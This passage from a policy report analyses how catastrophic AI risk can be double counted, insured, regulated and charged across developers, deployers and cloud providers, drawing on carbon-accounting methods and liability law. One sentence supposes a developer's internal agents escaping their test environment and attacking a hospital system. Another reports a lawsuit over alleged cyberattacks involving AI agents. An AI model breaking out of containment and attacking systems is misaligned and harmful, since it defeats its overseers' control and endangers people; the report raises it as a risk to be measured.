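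The market is concentrated enough that a single fault could plausibly affect many deployers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three developers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) hold about 80% of the market for the underlying models, and that three cloud providers supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking. If the three developers split their 80% equally, a fault at one of them would reach about 270 of every 1,000 deployers. The real number might be lower, because each developer offers several models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another developer. Insurers cannot easily check, because nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same developer or cloud.

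Hurricanes also cause many losses at once, but an insurer can limit its exposure by covering houses on different coasts. Losses from a faulty model are not confined to one region. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, describes a white paper in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time. Leung and colleagues add that insurers can estimate a hurricane's damage from its wind speed, while a model failure has no obvious scale of severity.

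So far insurers have mostly responded by limiting what they cover. Trout and colleagues say that policy limits are in the tens of millions of dollars and that policies often exclude large failures at AI developers. Munich Re's policy for model errors covers up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. If one fault led to 1,000 claims at that limit, they would total $50 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded any event that could cause "widespread" simultaneous incidents, and that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims.

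These exclusions protect insurers but leave the largest losses uninsured, much as some pathways are missing from every party's risk account. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public materials. They found no product that covers a developer's failure when it affects the customers of many insurers, though the actual contracts may differ from what insurers advertise. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", but a broker earns money when its clients can find cover.

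Insurers also have trouble adding up the risk they already hold. Hindustan Times reports Aon's estimate that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that an ordinary policy neither includes nor excludes it. Leung and colleagues point out that the same loss could look like a cyber incident, a professional error or a crime, each of which falls under a different kind of policy. An insurer that searched its policies for AI risk could therefore count one possible loss several times and miss another.

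Some people in the industry think the warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, does sell AI insurance. But RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also identifies five mechanisms by which AI could cause accumulated losses, and RAND is a non-profit research institute that doesn't sell insurance.

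Actual losses have been small. The insurer Allianz Commercial estimates that the AI cases it is tracking could cost the industry around $100 million in total, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). But small past losses are weak evidence against accumulation. If one shared fault caused all the losses in the example above, an insurer with ten years of data would almost certainly have seen no losses.

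### Which measure to use

The formula calculates the chance of at least one catastrophe. This is the right measure for checking a risk budget, because the budget limits that chance. Whoever calculates it needs to see several companies' accounts, remove the duplicates and have estimates that the companies made in comparable ways. If the probabilities are as small as in the example chain, adding up the probabilities of the distinct pathways is accurate enough. However, this measure counts a disaster that kills 60 people the same as one that kills 60,000.

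Expected loss accounts for the size of losses and can be added up exactly if each loss is counted once. It suits an insurer estimating the average cost of claims, or a government deciding which safeguard would prevent the most harm for its price. But it cannot show whether the losses would come one at a time or all at once. Regulators in other industries therefore often set several limits. Koessler and colleagues note that regulatory thresholds for deaths usually pair different numbers of deaths with different likelihoods instead of using a single average. For example, a regulator might accept an accident with 50 deaths once in a thousand years, but one with 5,000 deaths only once in a million years.

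Both measures need probabilities that hardly anyone can estimate reliably today. A list of pathways, each with one identifier, would be useful even without them. Sheh and Geappen describe a similar practice in the food industry, where a manufacturer records the batch numbers of its ingredients so that, if one is contaminated, the supplier can warn everyone else who bought from the same batch. In the example chain, C, K, D and P1 would all give the same identifier for the pathway through P1's product, so a regulator would see one pathway instead of the four entries now in the accounts. The regulator would also see any difference between the probabilities that D and K gave it.

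Software companies have begun to write similar ingredient lists for AI, known as bills of materials. Two of the main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for machine-learning models and their training data. A list of pathways could reuse these records of a system's components, but it would have to add how the system could cause harm. If each entry named the version of the model it depended on, a regulator could see which pathways might fail together.

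Companies would also have to agree on what counts as one pathway. D might list misuse through all its customers as a single entry, while P1 and P2 each list their own product. The developer of a hosted model could probably issue the identifiers, since it already has an account for each deployer, but no such record exists for published weights.

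## Counting the risk once, where a model is made or where it is used

A regulator would avoid double counting if it assigned each pathway to one party in advance. Countries already do something similar with greenhouse gases. Under the United Nations climate convention, each country reports the emissions from its own territory, so no tonne appears in two national reports and the reports can be added together.

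### Production and consumption accounts

A report of this kind is a production-based account, also called a territorial account. Its critics object that it ignores who the emissions were for. When a British household buys a washing machine made in China, the factory's emissions go into China's account, although the factory made the machine for a customer in Britain. A consumption-based account assigns them to Britain. Defra's *UK and England's Carbon Footprint Summary of Methods 2026* (2026), from the British environment ministry, gives the basic calculation:

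consumption emissions = production emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

If a country emits 100 tonnes, 30 of them in making exports, and its imports caused 10 tonnes abroad, its consumption emissions are 80 tonnes. One country's exports are another's imports, so counting by production and counting by consumption give the same world total. Each method counts a tonne once if every country uses it.

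Emissions from international flights and shipping are an exception, because most of them occur outside any country's territory. The British government lists them separately from its territorial total, and Our World in Data's *Share of global CO₂ consumption-based emissions* (2026) includes them only in the figure for the whole world. In this report's terms, they are a gap in the national accounts.

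Goods that cross several borders cause a different difficulty. Suppose Indian steel goes into a car built in Germany and sold in Norway. Peters (2008), in *From production-based to consumption-based national emission inventories*, describes two ways to build a consumption account. One assigns the steel's emissions to Germany, which imported the steel, and the other assigns them to Norway, where the car was sold.

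Some countries' emissions differ greatly depending on whether they are counted by production or by consumption. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimates that the country's territorial emissions were 384 million tonnes in 2023 and its consumption emissions 699 million, which is 82% more. A third measure, covering British residents and companies wherever they operate, gives 480 million. China is a net exporter of emissions. Steven Davis and Ken Caldeira estimated in 2010 that 22.5% of its 2004 emissions went, on balance, into goods for consumers elsewhere. Ritchie (2025), in *Per capita CO₂ emission in China now match those in the UK*, found that the two countries' carbon dioxide emissions per person were level in 2022 after adjusting for trade. Without the adjustment, China's figure is much higher.

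### The case for each account

The main argument for consumption accounts is that a country can reduce its territorial emissions by importing what it used to make. According to Peters (2011), emissions from making traded goods and services rose from 4.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 (20% of the world total) to 7.8 billion in 2008 (26%). By 2008 the net transfer of emissions from developing to developed countries was six times the reductions achieved under the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emission targets for developed countries.

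British figures show a similar difference. *Carbon footprint for the UK and England to 2022* (2025), an official statistical report, finds that territorial emissions fell by 48% between 1996 and 2022 but consumption emissions fell by only 10%. Emissions linked to imports from China rose from 21 million to 85 million tonnes. The statisticians suggest that Britain's move from manufacturing to services may explain the difference.

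These figures do not show that climate policy drove the factories abroad, because production also moves for other reasons, such as cheaper labour. Economists usually reserve the term "carbon leakage" for an increase in foreign emissions caused by a climate policy at home. Our World in Data's *How do CO2 emissions compare when we adjust for trade?* suggests checking whether consumption emissions rise while territorial emissions fall. In Britain both fell, so the decline is not only an effect of accounting, and Ritchie attributes most of it to the end of coal power.

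The case for production accounts is mostly practical. A government can inspect a power station in its own territory, limit its emissions and fine its owner. It has no such power over a foreign steelworks, even if its own citizens use the steel. Production data are also better. To estimate emissions from imports, researchers at the University of Leeds combine trade statistics with emissions data from many countries, and the British government warns that the results are less robust than domestic figures. Older research on the British estimates put the standard error of the total at between 3.3% and 5.5%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in estimates of AI risk.

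In 2008, Peters thought this uncertainty and the wide range of activities covered could make consumption accounts difficult to use directly in climate policy. He also discussed a compromise that weights the two accounts so that producers and consumers share responsibility. National targets still use territorial emissions, and no country has to publish a consumption account, although the UK does. Its official climate advisers want it to continue, according to ESCoE's *The UK's hidden carbon footprint*.

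### The European Union's carbon border charge

An importing country can influence foreign factories without regulating them by charging for their emissions at the border. The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism does this for cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. During a trial period that began in 2023, importers had to report the emissions from making these goods. Imports since the definitive phase began in January 2026 carry a charge, but importers only start buying the certificates that pay for it in February 2027.

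The certificates cost about the same as the permits that European factories need for their own emissions. A foreign factory may already have paid a carbon price at home, so the EU lets the importer deduct it. Suppose that making a consignment of steel released 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, that the European price is €80 a tonne and that the steelworks paid €30 a tonne to its own government. The importer then owes 2 × (80 − 30) = €100 instead of €160. Together the two governments collect €160, which is what a European steelworks would pay on the same emissions if it had to buy all its permits. (European factories still receive some permits free, and the EU reduces the border charge to match until the free permits end in 2034.)

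The deduction stops the 2 tonnes from being charged for twice, but they are still counted twice, once in the exporting country's territorial account and once in the importer's declaration to the EU. This does no harm as long as nobody adds the two figures together, because the importer pays only the difference in price.

The deduction covers only a price, however. The importer must prove that somebody paid the foreign charge, and must subtract any rebate. If the exporting country had instead ordered its steelworks to install cleaner furnaces, the importer could not deduct what the furnaces cost. The importer would benefit only because cleaner steel has fewer emissions to charge for. This matters for AI because AI laws mostly impose obligations rather than prices.

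### Passing emissions on with the product

In 2021, Robert Kaplan of Harvard Business School and Karthik Ramanna of Oxford proposed a way for companies to count each tonne of emissions once. Inside Energy & Environment, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains their method, called E-ledgers. Each company keeps a ledger of its own emissions and those that came with its purchases. When it sells a product, it passes the product's share to the buyer. A steel mill adds the emissions of its furnaces to those that came with its ore, coal and electricity, and passes the total on with the steel it sells. The carmaker adds its own emissions and passes the total to the dealer, who passes it to the driver. Value-added tax moves along a supply chain in much the same way.

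In the coal example from the GHG Protocol, the mine would pass 5 tonnes of emissions to the generator, which would pass 105 to the utility. The utility would pass all 105 to the consumer, including the part for electricity lost in its wires. The mine, the generator and the utility would then hold none. Under scope 3 reporting, each of the four counts all 105 tonnes.

In October 2025 a coalition of nineteen companies launched Carbon Measures to put the idea into practice. Its members include ExxonMobil, BASF and Bayer. With the International Chamber of Commerce, it is appointing an expert panel to write the rules. It also wants standards for emissions per unit of products such as steel, concrete and fuel. Covington expected the framework to take about two years to develop, with wider use between 2027 and 2032.

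Supporters of counting emissions once say scope 3 figures are mostly guesses about what other companies do. Green Building Law Update (2026), written by an environmental lawyer, argues that a tonne of carbon should have one holder at a time, as a liability does in financial accounts. A buyer could then compare two suppliers' steel and choose the steel with lower emissions. It quotes ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, who thinks blaming a supplier for its scope 3 emissions is as unreasonable as blaming McDonald's when its customers are overweight.

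The critics reply that the companies best placed to change would end up with few emissions in their accounts. NewClimate Institute, a climate policy research group, points out that most of an oil company's emissions come from burning what it sells. If these emissions were assigned to customers, the company could "shed responsibility for the vast majority" of its emissions while it keeps expanding production. Carbon Measures says it wants to complement the present system, not replace it. The institute doubts this because ExxonMobil has called the use of the GHG Protocol to manage company emissions "flawed and counterproductive".

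In 2026 eight people signed a statement against a parallel system of carbon accounting, according to IPE, a magazine for pension funds. They included the economist Nicholas Stern, David Blood of Generation Investment Management and Paul Polman, a former head of Unilever. The signatories argued that two sets of accounts would raise costs and make companies harder to compare, and that counting by product would hide how whole businesses need to change. They asked Carbon Measures to join the GHG Protocol's existing work on product emissions instead.

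A ledger does remove the overlap, and it would probably give buyers better figures than industry averages. But the last holder is often a driver or a householder, who keeps no ledger and has little influence over steelmaking, and Covington's lawyers say it is unclear who would track emissions that reach consumers. Woods's comparison also leaves out harm to third parties. The weight of a McDonald's customer mainly affects the customer, whereas the emissions from a car affect people who had no part in the sale, as an AI catastrophe would.

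### The three methods in the example chain

A maker account would be the closest equivalent in AI to the production account. It would assign each pathway to the developer that trained the model. A user account would assign it to whoever decides how the model is used, which is how this report defines direct risk. The parallel applies only to who answers for the risk, because a factory has already released its emissions when it ships the goods, while most of the risk from a model comes after the developer has sold access to it.

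With a ledger, a company would pass on to its customers the risk it had taken on by the time of the sale. In the example chain, D's internal use of its model carries a risk of 3. If D counted this as part of the risk of making the model, it would divide the 3 among its customers. Suppose P1 sends two-thirds of the requests and P2 one-third. P1 would then take on 2 and P2 1, in addition to the risk from their own products.

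| Party | Maker account | User account | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| P2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three methods give the true total, unlike the six overlapping accounts, but they divide it very differently among the companies. D has nine-tenths of the risk under one method and none under another. E has the same figure under all three because it is the only user of the model it makes. K and C have no risk under any of them, though K could switch off every system in the chain.

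The maker account suits a regulator with few inspectors, since there are far fewer developers than deployers. But under it, P1's figure is 0 whether or not it checks its customers. If P1 stopped checking and its pathway rose from 4 to 6, the increase would appear in D's figure. The user account gives P1 a reason to check, but D could weaken the model's refusals without changing its own figure of 3.

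The ledger has the problem that critics of Carbon Measures describe, in a worse form. D trains the model and sets its filters, but its account shows no risk. P1 has taken on a risk of 2 from D's internal use, which it can reduce only by buying from somebody else. The ledger should not really stop at P1 either. If P1 passed the risk on to its subscribers, as a car dealer passes emissions to the driver, the risk of 6 would belong to people who file no accounts.

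Another difference from steel is that D's internal risk is the same however many customers it has, whereas each tonne of steel has a fixed amount of past emissions and goes to one buyer. If a third deployer joined and sent as many requests as P1, P1's share of D's 3 would fall from 2 to 1.2 and its account would fall from 6 to 5.2, although neither P1 nor D had become safer. A ledger entry would also go out of date, because D can change the model after the sale and P1 can change its product. If a developer published its model's weights, there might be no sale to attach an entry to.

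### Two countries with different methods

Now suppose that P1 is in country Y and the other five companies are in country X. Each country chooses between the maker account and the user account:

| Method in X | Method in Y | Counted in X | Counted in Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Maker | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| User | User | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Maker | User | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| User | Maker | 6 | 0 | 6 |

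If country X uses the maker account and country Y uses the user account, both count the pathway through P1's product, and the sum is 14. If they swap methods, neither counts it. Each country may have applied its rules correctly, so an auditor who checked only one of them would find no mistake. The GHG Protocol has the same problem when two owners of a power plant draw their boundaries differently.

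Y could copy the EU's deduction. P1 would report its 4, Y would subtract whatever X had already counted for the same pathway, leaving 0, and the sum would be 10. To do this, Y would have to know whether D's account in X includes the pathway, and at what value. Suppose D had put the pathway at 1 and P1 had correctly put it at 4. If Y subtracted only the 1, it would count the other 3 and the sum would still be 10. If Y left out the whole pathway because X had already counted it, the sum would be 7.

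Maker accounts also allow a kind of leakage. Suppose all six companies are in X again and strict rules there make D's model expensive. P2 switches to a foreign developer with weaker safeguards, and the risk through its product rises from 2 to 3. X's maker account falls from 10 to 8, even though the risk from the chain's products and internal systems rises from 10 to 11. A user account would show the increase, but X might have no power over the developer responsible for it.

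Neither the maker account nor the user account shows how much risk a country's own residents face. This hardly matters for carbon, because a tonne does the same damage to the climate wherever it is released, but a catastrophe from AI could be concentrated in one place. If D's internal agents broke out of their test environment, they could attack a hospital system in Y, where nobody had bought anything from D. Y would need to include part of D's 3 in its estimate, but neither account would give it a reason to.

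### California and the European Union

AI laws already combine these approaches. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is close to a maker account. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model before they release it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If D and E are large enough, the law covers all four pathways in the example through two companies. P1, P2, K and C have none of these duties unless they also train such models.

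The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and requires most providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The Act also covers deployers in the EU, whose duties differ from those of providers, and foreign companies if people in the EU use what their AI systems produce. This partly answers the objection that importing countries cannot regulate foreign factories. The EU cannot easily inspect a developer's offices in San Francisco, but it can demand documents, fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model from the European market. The border charge does not go this far, since the importer pays it and the foreign factory need not deal with the EU.

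Suppose that D is in California and P1 sells its product in France. D has to satisfy both laws and include the pathway through P1's product in its assessment for each. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", including risks from the development and use of the model. D might read this as covering only P1's pathway, which has a risk of 4. It might also include its other pathways, for a total of 9, because a catastrophe that began in California could spread to Europe. Adding D's figure to California's 10 would give between 14 and 19. E would probably appear only in California's figure, because it has not placed its model on any market.

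Neither law requires a probability estimate, so nobody could do this sum at present. Today D mostly has to complete two sets of paperwork about the same risk, but it has to build the safeguards only once. If California required a filter that stopped 90% of dangerous requests and the EU required one that stopped 95%, a single filter that stopped 95% would satisfy both. The stricter of two safety duties therefore usually sets the cost, whereas two taxes on the same tonne add up, which is why the EU needs its deduction.

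D could still pay two fines for hiding a serious incident that both laws required it to report. California could seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the European Commission could fine D up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither law provides for deducting a fine paid under the other. D would probably call this double punishment, but the regulators could reply that D had kept the incident from two governments, each of which needed to protect its own residents.

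The same reasoning applies if California and the EU ever set numerical risk budgets. A global climate target needs national emissions accounts that add up, so each tonne should appear in only one. But a Californian risk budget would limit the risk to Californians, and a European one the risk to Europeans. If a catastrophe through P1's product could harm both groups, both governments should count that risk, and D would answer to both groups. The risk would be double counted only if somebody added the two figures to get a world total.

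The duplicated paperwork is easier to fix. SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reporting under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own. California could extend this to reports made to the EU, and the EU could do the same for reports made to California. They would still have to agree on what counts as an incident, and each would need a copy of every report, since a regulator that relies on the other to read it may miss a warning.

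## Charging every party for the whole risk

Under a full charge, every party that shares a risk pays for all of it. If four companies share an expected loss (the damage multiplied by its yearly probability) of $10 million a year, they pay $40 million a year between them. All the methods in the previous section count each pathway once, but they all leave some company with a figure of 0 even though it could reduce the risk. As accounting, a full charge is the most extreme form of double counting, but there is a good argument that charges meant to encourage precautions have to overlap in this way.

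### Why the charges have to exceed the loss

Suppose D could build a filter for $4 million a year, and the filter would cut the expected loss from the pathway through P1's product by $10 million. The filter is worth building. If D is charged for the whole loss, the filter saves it $10 million, so D will build it. But if C, K, D and P1 are each charged for a quarter, the filter saves D only $2.5 million, and D does better not to build it. The other three companies have the same problem with their own safeguards.

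A party that pays a share s of the expected loss bears the full cost of its effort but gains only s times the loss that the effort prevents. It therefore stops when further effort would cost more than s times the loss it would prevent. The best stopping point for society is where further effort would cost as much as the whole loss it would prevent, and the party stops there only if s = 1. The same is true of every party that can affect the loss, so if there are n of them, their charges must add up to n times the expected loss.

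*Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting* (Caro, Corbett and colleagues, 2013) models a supply chain as a set of processes, where any combination of firms can influence each process's emissions. A planner allocates emissions to the firms and taxes each firm in proportion to its allocation. Even if the tax on a tonne equals the damage it does, the firms make optimal efforts to cut emissions only if the planner allocates more tonnes than the chain emits. An earlier version, *Carbon-Optimal and Carbon-Neutral Supply Chains* (2011), called the usual focus on avoiding double counting "misguided" where the purpose is to set incentives.

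The six accounts in the example chain add up to 36, against a true risk of 10. A regulator estimating the total risk has to remove the duplicates, but one setting charges should keep them, at least for parties that can reduce the risk. If C could do nothing to make its customers safer, charging it would raise money without reducing the risk.

A regulator could keep one set of figures that adds up to the true risk and correct the parties' incentives by charging a higher rate. If two parties each answer for half of a loss but pay $2 per dollar of that half, each has as much reason to prevent the loss as if it were charged for the whole.

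The same difficulty arises when people work in a team. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström considered a group whose members share what they produce together. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, writes the sharing rule as a payment s₁(x) to the first member, s₂(x) to the second and so on, where x is the team's output. The payments have to use up the output exactly:

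s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x

When a team shares out exactly what it earns, $1 of extra output raises the members' total pay by $1. Each member would work as hard as is worthwhile only if their own pay rose by the full $1, but in a team of n members, total pay would then rise by n dollars. No sharing rule can satisfy both conditions unless the team has one member. Holmström's solution is for an outsider, whom he calls the principal, to run a scheme in which total payments do not equal the team's earnings. For AI, the outsider would be the regulator, who would collect more than the loss.

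### An example with two parties

Suppose that two parties can each make an effort to prevent a catastrophe. Their efforts are e₁ and e₂, and all amounts are in millions of dollars a year:

expected loss = 50 − 10e₁ − 10e₂

cost of each party's effort = 5 × (its effort)²

Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. A party that pays a share s of the loss saves 10s per extra unit of effort, and at effort e the next unit costs 10e, so it stops at e = s. A party that pays nothing makes no effort, one that pays half makes an effort of 0.5, and one that pays the whole loss makes an effort of 1.

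| Who pays for the loss | Efforts | Expected loss | Cost of efforts | Loss plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither party | 0 and 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| One party, in full | 1 and 0 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Both parties, half each | 0.5 and 0.5 | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| Both parties, in full | 1 and 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Only charging both parties in full achieves the lowest possible total, 40. An even split is better than charging one party, because two parties each making half the effort prevent as much loss as one making the full effort, at half the total cost. This ranking depends on the two parties being equally able to reduce the loss. If party 2 could do nothing to reduce it, charging party 1 alone would be best.

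An even split does worse as the number of parties grows. If four parties had the same abilities, full charges would reduce the total from 50 to 30, but an even split would reduce it only to 41.25. This comparison is more relevant because P1's pathway has four parties, although nobody knows what real safeguards would cost or prevent.

Both parties pay the full expected loss of 30, so the regulator collects 60. It can return the extra 30 by paying each party a fixed refund of 15. The refund does not weaken either party's incentive to reduce the loss, because it stays the same whatever the party does. A party that reduces the loss by 10 still pays 10 less.

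The regulator has to base the refund on an estimate of the loss that would remain if everyone made a proper effort. An error in the estimate would cost one side some money, but it would not change the parties' efforts, provided they stayed in business. If the regulator instead returned half of whatever it collected, a party that reduced the loss by 10 would pay 10 less but get 5 less back, so it would again have only half the incentive. The same would happen, more slowly, if the regulator reset the refund every year to match the latest loss.

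Refunds would also let the regulator decide who bears the cost without changing who has a reason to take care. If a catastrophe in the example chain would cost $10 billion, each unit of risk (a 1 in 10,000 chance per year) is an expected loss of $1 million. Full charges would then collect $36 million a year on an expected loss of $10 million. The regulator could set fixed refunds of $10 million each for C and K and $6 million for D. Each company would end up paying for its direct risk only:

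| Party | Full charge | Fixed refund | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| P2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| K | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 26 | 10 |

K normally pays nothing, but if it became careless and the risk through P1's product rose from 4 to 5, K would have to pay $1 million. C, D and P1 would each pay an extra $1 million as well, although K was at fault. This gives them a reason to watch K, but they would understandably think it unfair.

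### Companies that leave, collude or cannot pay

Without refunds, full charges can close down a chain that is worth more than it costs. In the two-party example, each party pays 30 a year in charges and 5 for its effort. If each earns 25 before these costs, the chain earns 50 and costs society 40, so it should continue. But both parties would lose 10 and would leave. If each received a refund of 15, its total costs would fall to 20 and it would stay.

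Equal refunds are not always enough to keep both parties. If party 1 earned 40 and party 2 earned 10, the total would still be 50, but party 2 would leave. The regulator could keep both by refunding 3 to party 1 and 27 to party 2. To do so, it would have to know roughly what each company earned, and each company would have a reason to understate its earnings.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that strict liability (liability without fault) could discourage the use of AI agents if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the exposure. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), by contrast, supports a related rule that would make negligent deployers and users of generative AI liable for the whole of a shared harm. It argues that stronger incentives to invest in safety and insurance would justify slower deployment. Whether slower deployment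 is worthwhile depends mostly on how large the risk is, and neither paper gives an estimate that would settle the question.

Full charges also encourage mergers. If the two parties merged, the combined company would pay 30 instead of 60, and it would still make both efforts because it would bear the whole loss. That may be fine in the example, but a regulator might not want a tax rule to push the few large developers into buying their deployers.

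Separate companies could instead coordinate. Because the two parties together pay $2 for each $1 of expected loss, their best joint choice would be efforts of 2 instead of 1. The expected loss would fall to 10, but the efforts would cost 40, for a total of 50, which is as bad as no charge at all. Too much safety doesn't seem the most likely failure in AI, though, and concealment is a more serious worry. Hiding a dollar of loss saves the two companies two dollars between them. A full charge gives every company in the chain a financial reason to keep quiet about a failure, whereas under a single-party charge the company that pays nothing has none.

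A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose the catastrophe in the example would cost $1 billion, and its yearly probability starts at 5% and falls by one percentage point for each unit of effort. These figures give the same expected losses as before. Each party must pay the full $1 billion after a catastrophe, but party 2 has only $400 million. Reducing the probability by one percentage point therefore saves party 2 an expected $4 million instead of $10 million, so its effort is 0.4. The total rises from 40 to 41.8. A real catastrophe could cost far more, and many deployers are small.

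Collecting the charge every year, before any catastrophe, would largely avoid this. At full effort, party 2 would owe $30 million a year, or $15 million after the refund. A company with $400 million could afford either amount for a while. But to calculate the charge, the regulator would need an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and companies in the same chain can have very different estimates. To set a charge after the event, the regulator would only need to measure the damage.

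Insurance would not fully solve the problem either. Insurers currently limit their cover for AI to tens of millions of dollars, and a company whose insurer pays the damages gains little from extra care unless the insurer can observe that care and reduce the premium. Companies also dislike large, unlikely losses even when they can afford them. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmström's solution does not generally work when team members are risk-averse, but that a balanced contract sometimes can. Its "massacre" contract punishes all but one member when the result is bad. A regulator could hardly defend a rule that spared one company in order to make the others more careful.

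### Contracts between the parties

Economists often argue that it does not matter whom the law charges if the parties can make contracts easily, an argument known as the Coase theorem. Suppose the regulator charges party 1 for the whole loss and party 2 for nothing. Party 2's full effort would save party 1 $10 million a year and cost party 2 only $5 million. Party 1 could pay party 2 $7 million to make that effort, and both would gain. The total cost would fall from $45 million to $40 million a year, the same as if both parties were charged for the whole loss.

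The contract works only if party 1 can check that party 2 made the effort. Some efforts in the AI chain are easy to check. D can see the requests from P1's product and can write a contract that lets it cut P1 off, but it cannot easily see how carefully P1 checks its customers' identities. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single actor in the chain has a complete picture of the system. The users know best how they will use it, but may not know about faults that somebody further up the chain has already found.

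If party 1 cannot see party 2's effort, it can only make party 2's payment depend on the loss. To give party 2 a full incentive, party 1 would have to pass on the whole $30 million. But then party 1 would recover everything it paid the regulator and have no reason to take care itself. Caro and colleagues studied a similar case, in which one firm voluntarily offsets the emissions of its whole supply chain and recovers part of the cost from the other firms. There too, the emissions allocated to the firms had to add up to more than the total.

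A large company might do better by requiring safeguards than by passing on costs. Caro and colleagues also compared a single firm that offsets all emissions with a powerful firm that enforces a reduction target throughout the supply chain, and found that neither was always better. In AI, a large cloud provider could impose safeguards on a small developer, but would have much less power over one that rents a large share of the provider's machines.

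Contracts also create weaker incentives when some companies have little money. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, studied people who work on a project in sequence and know things their employer does not. The Coase theorem fails in their model because nobody can be made to pay more than they have, so it matters how the employer divides the rewards. Likewise, a contract that makes a start-up responsible for a billion-dollar loss gives it no incentive beyond the value of what it owns.

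### Negligence

Courts can also give each party a full incentive to take care, without collecting the loss twice, by using a negligence rule. Under this rule, a party pays damages only if it took less care than the law requires. William Landes and Richard Posner analysed the rule for cases with several wrongdoers in 1980, and Steven Shavell treated it more fully in a 1987 book on accident law.

Suppose a court requires an effort of 1 from each party in the example. If both comply, each spends 5 on safeguards and neither pays damages. If party 2 cuts its effort to 0.9 while party 1 complies, party 2 alone is negligent and is liable for the whole expected loss of 31. Including the 4.05 it spends on effort, it pays 35.05 instead of 5. Party 1 would also be charged the whole loss if it alone cut its effort, so both comply. This still works if the court would divide the damages equally when both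 parties were negligent, because half of the loss is also much more than the 5 that compliance costs.

The rule depends on a court knowing how much care to require. Charging each party for the whole loss does not, because each party weighs that loss against the cost of its own safeguards. If the court wrongly set the standard at 0.5, both parties would make an effort of 0.5, and the total would be 42.5, as under an even split. For AI, hardly anyone knows what the standard should be. Blycha and colleagues describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. A judgment might show what a court expects of a developer, but it would show little about what courts expect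 of cloud providers or deployers.

A negligence rule also leaves victims to bear the remaining loss, which is still an expected 30 when both parties comply. The companies ignore that 30 when they decide whether to sell the product at all. If the chain earned 35 a year, the companies would spend 10 on safeguards and keep 25, although the chain cost society 40. A full charge with refunds would collect 30 from them, so they would stop selling the product.

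### Joint and several liability

When several parties are liable for the same harm, many legal systems hold them jointly and severally liable. The victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them, but can recover it only once. The party that paid can then claim from the others, through what is called contribution or recourse. Suppose P1 and D are both liable for €10 million, the victim sues D and a court decides that P1 was 70% responsible. D pays the victim €10 million and claims €7 million from P1. If P1 has gone bankrupt, D bears the whole €10 million.

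Under joint and several liability, every party can face a claim for the whole loss, but the parties together pay it only once, and after recourse each bears a share. If the two parties in the example were liable without fault and always divided the damages equally, each would make an effort of 0.5 and the total would be 42.5. The rule therefore protects victims well but does not provide the extra payment that Caro and colleagues call for. Fines on top of damages might provide it, since a government can fine each party separately.

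Joint liability helps most when one party cannot pay its full share. In the $1 billion catastrophe, each party might be responsible for half, but party 2 might have only $400 million. If the victims could claim only half from each party, they would be $100 million short. With joint liability, party 1 would pay the missing $100 million. Party 1 would also have slightly more reason to take care, because it would expect to pay $600 million instead of $500 million, and the yearly total would fall from 43.05 to 42.6.

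American states differ on joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover full damages from any one liable party. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* reports that Nevada and Oregon generally make each negligent party pay only its own share, but keep joint and several liability for certain environmental harms, such as toxic spills in Nevada. The paper cites these exceptions as precedents for its proposal on generative AI. Joint liability helps if jurors shift blame from the AI system to its user, because the victim can still recover the whole amount from the deployer, but it does not help if they shift blame only to the victim, as happened in 23 of the records (24%) from the paper's experiments with mock jurors.

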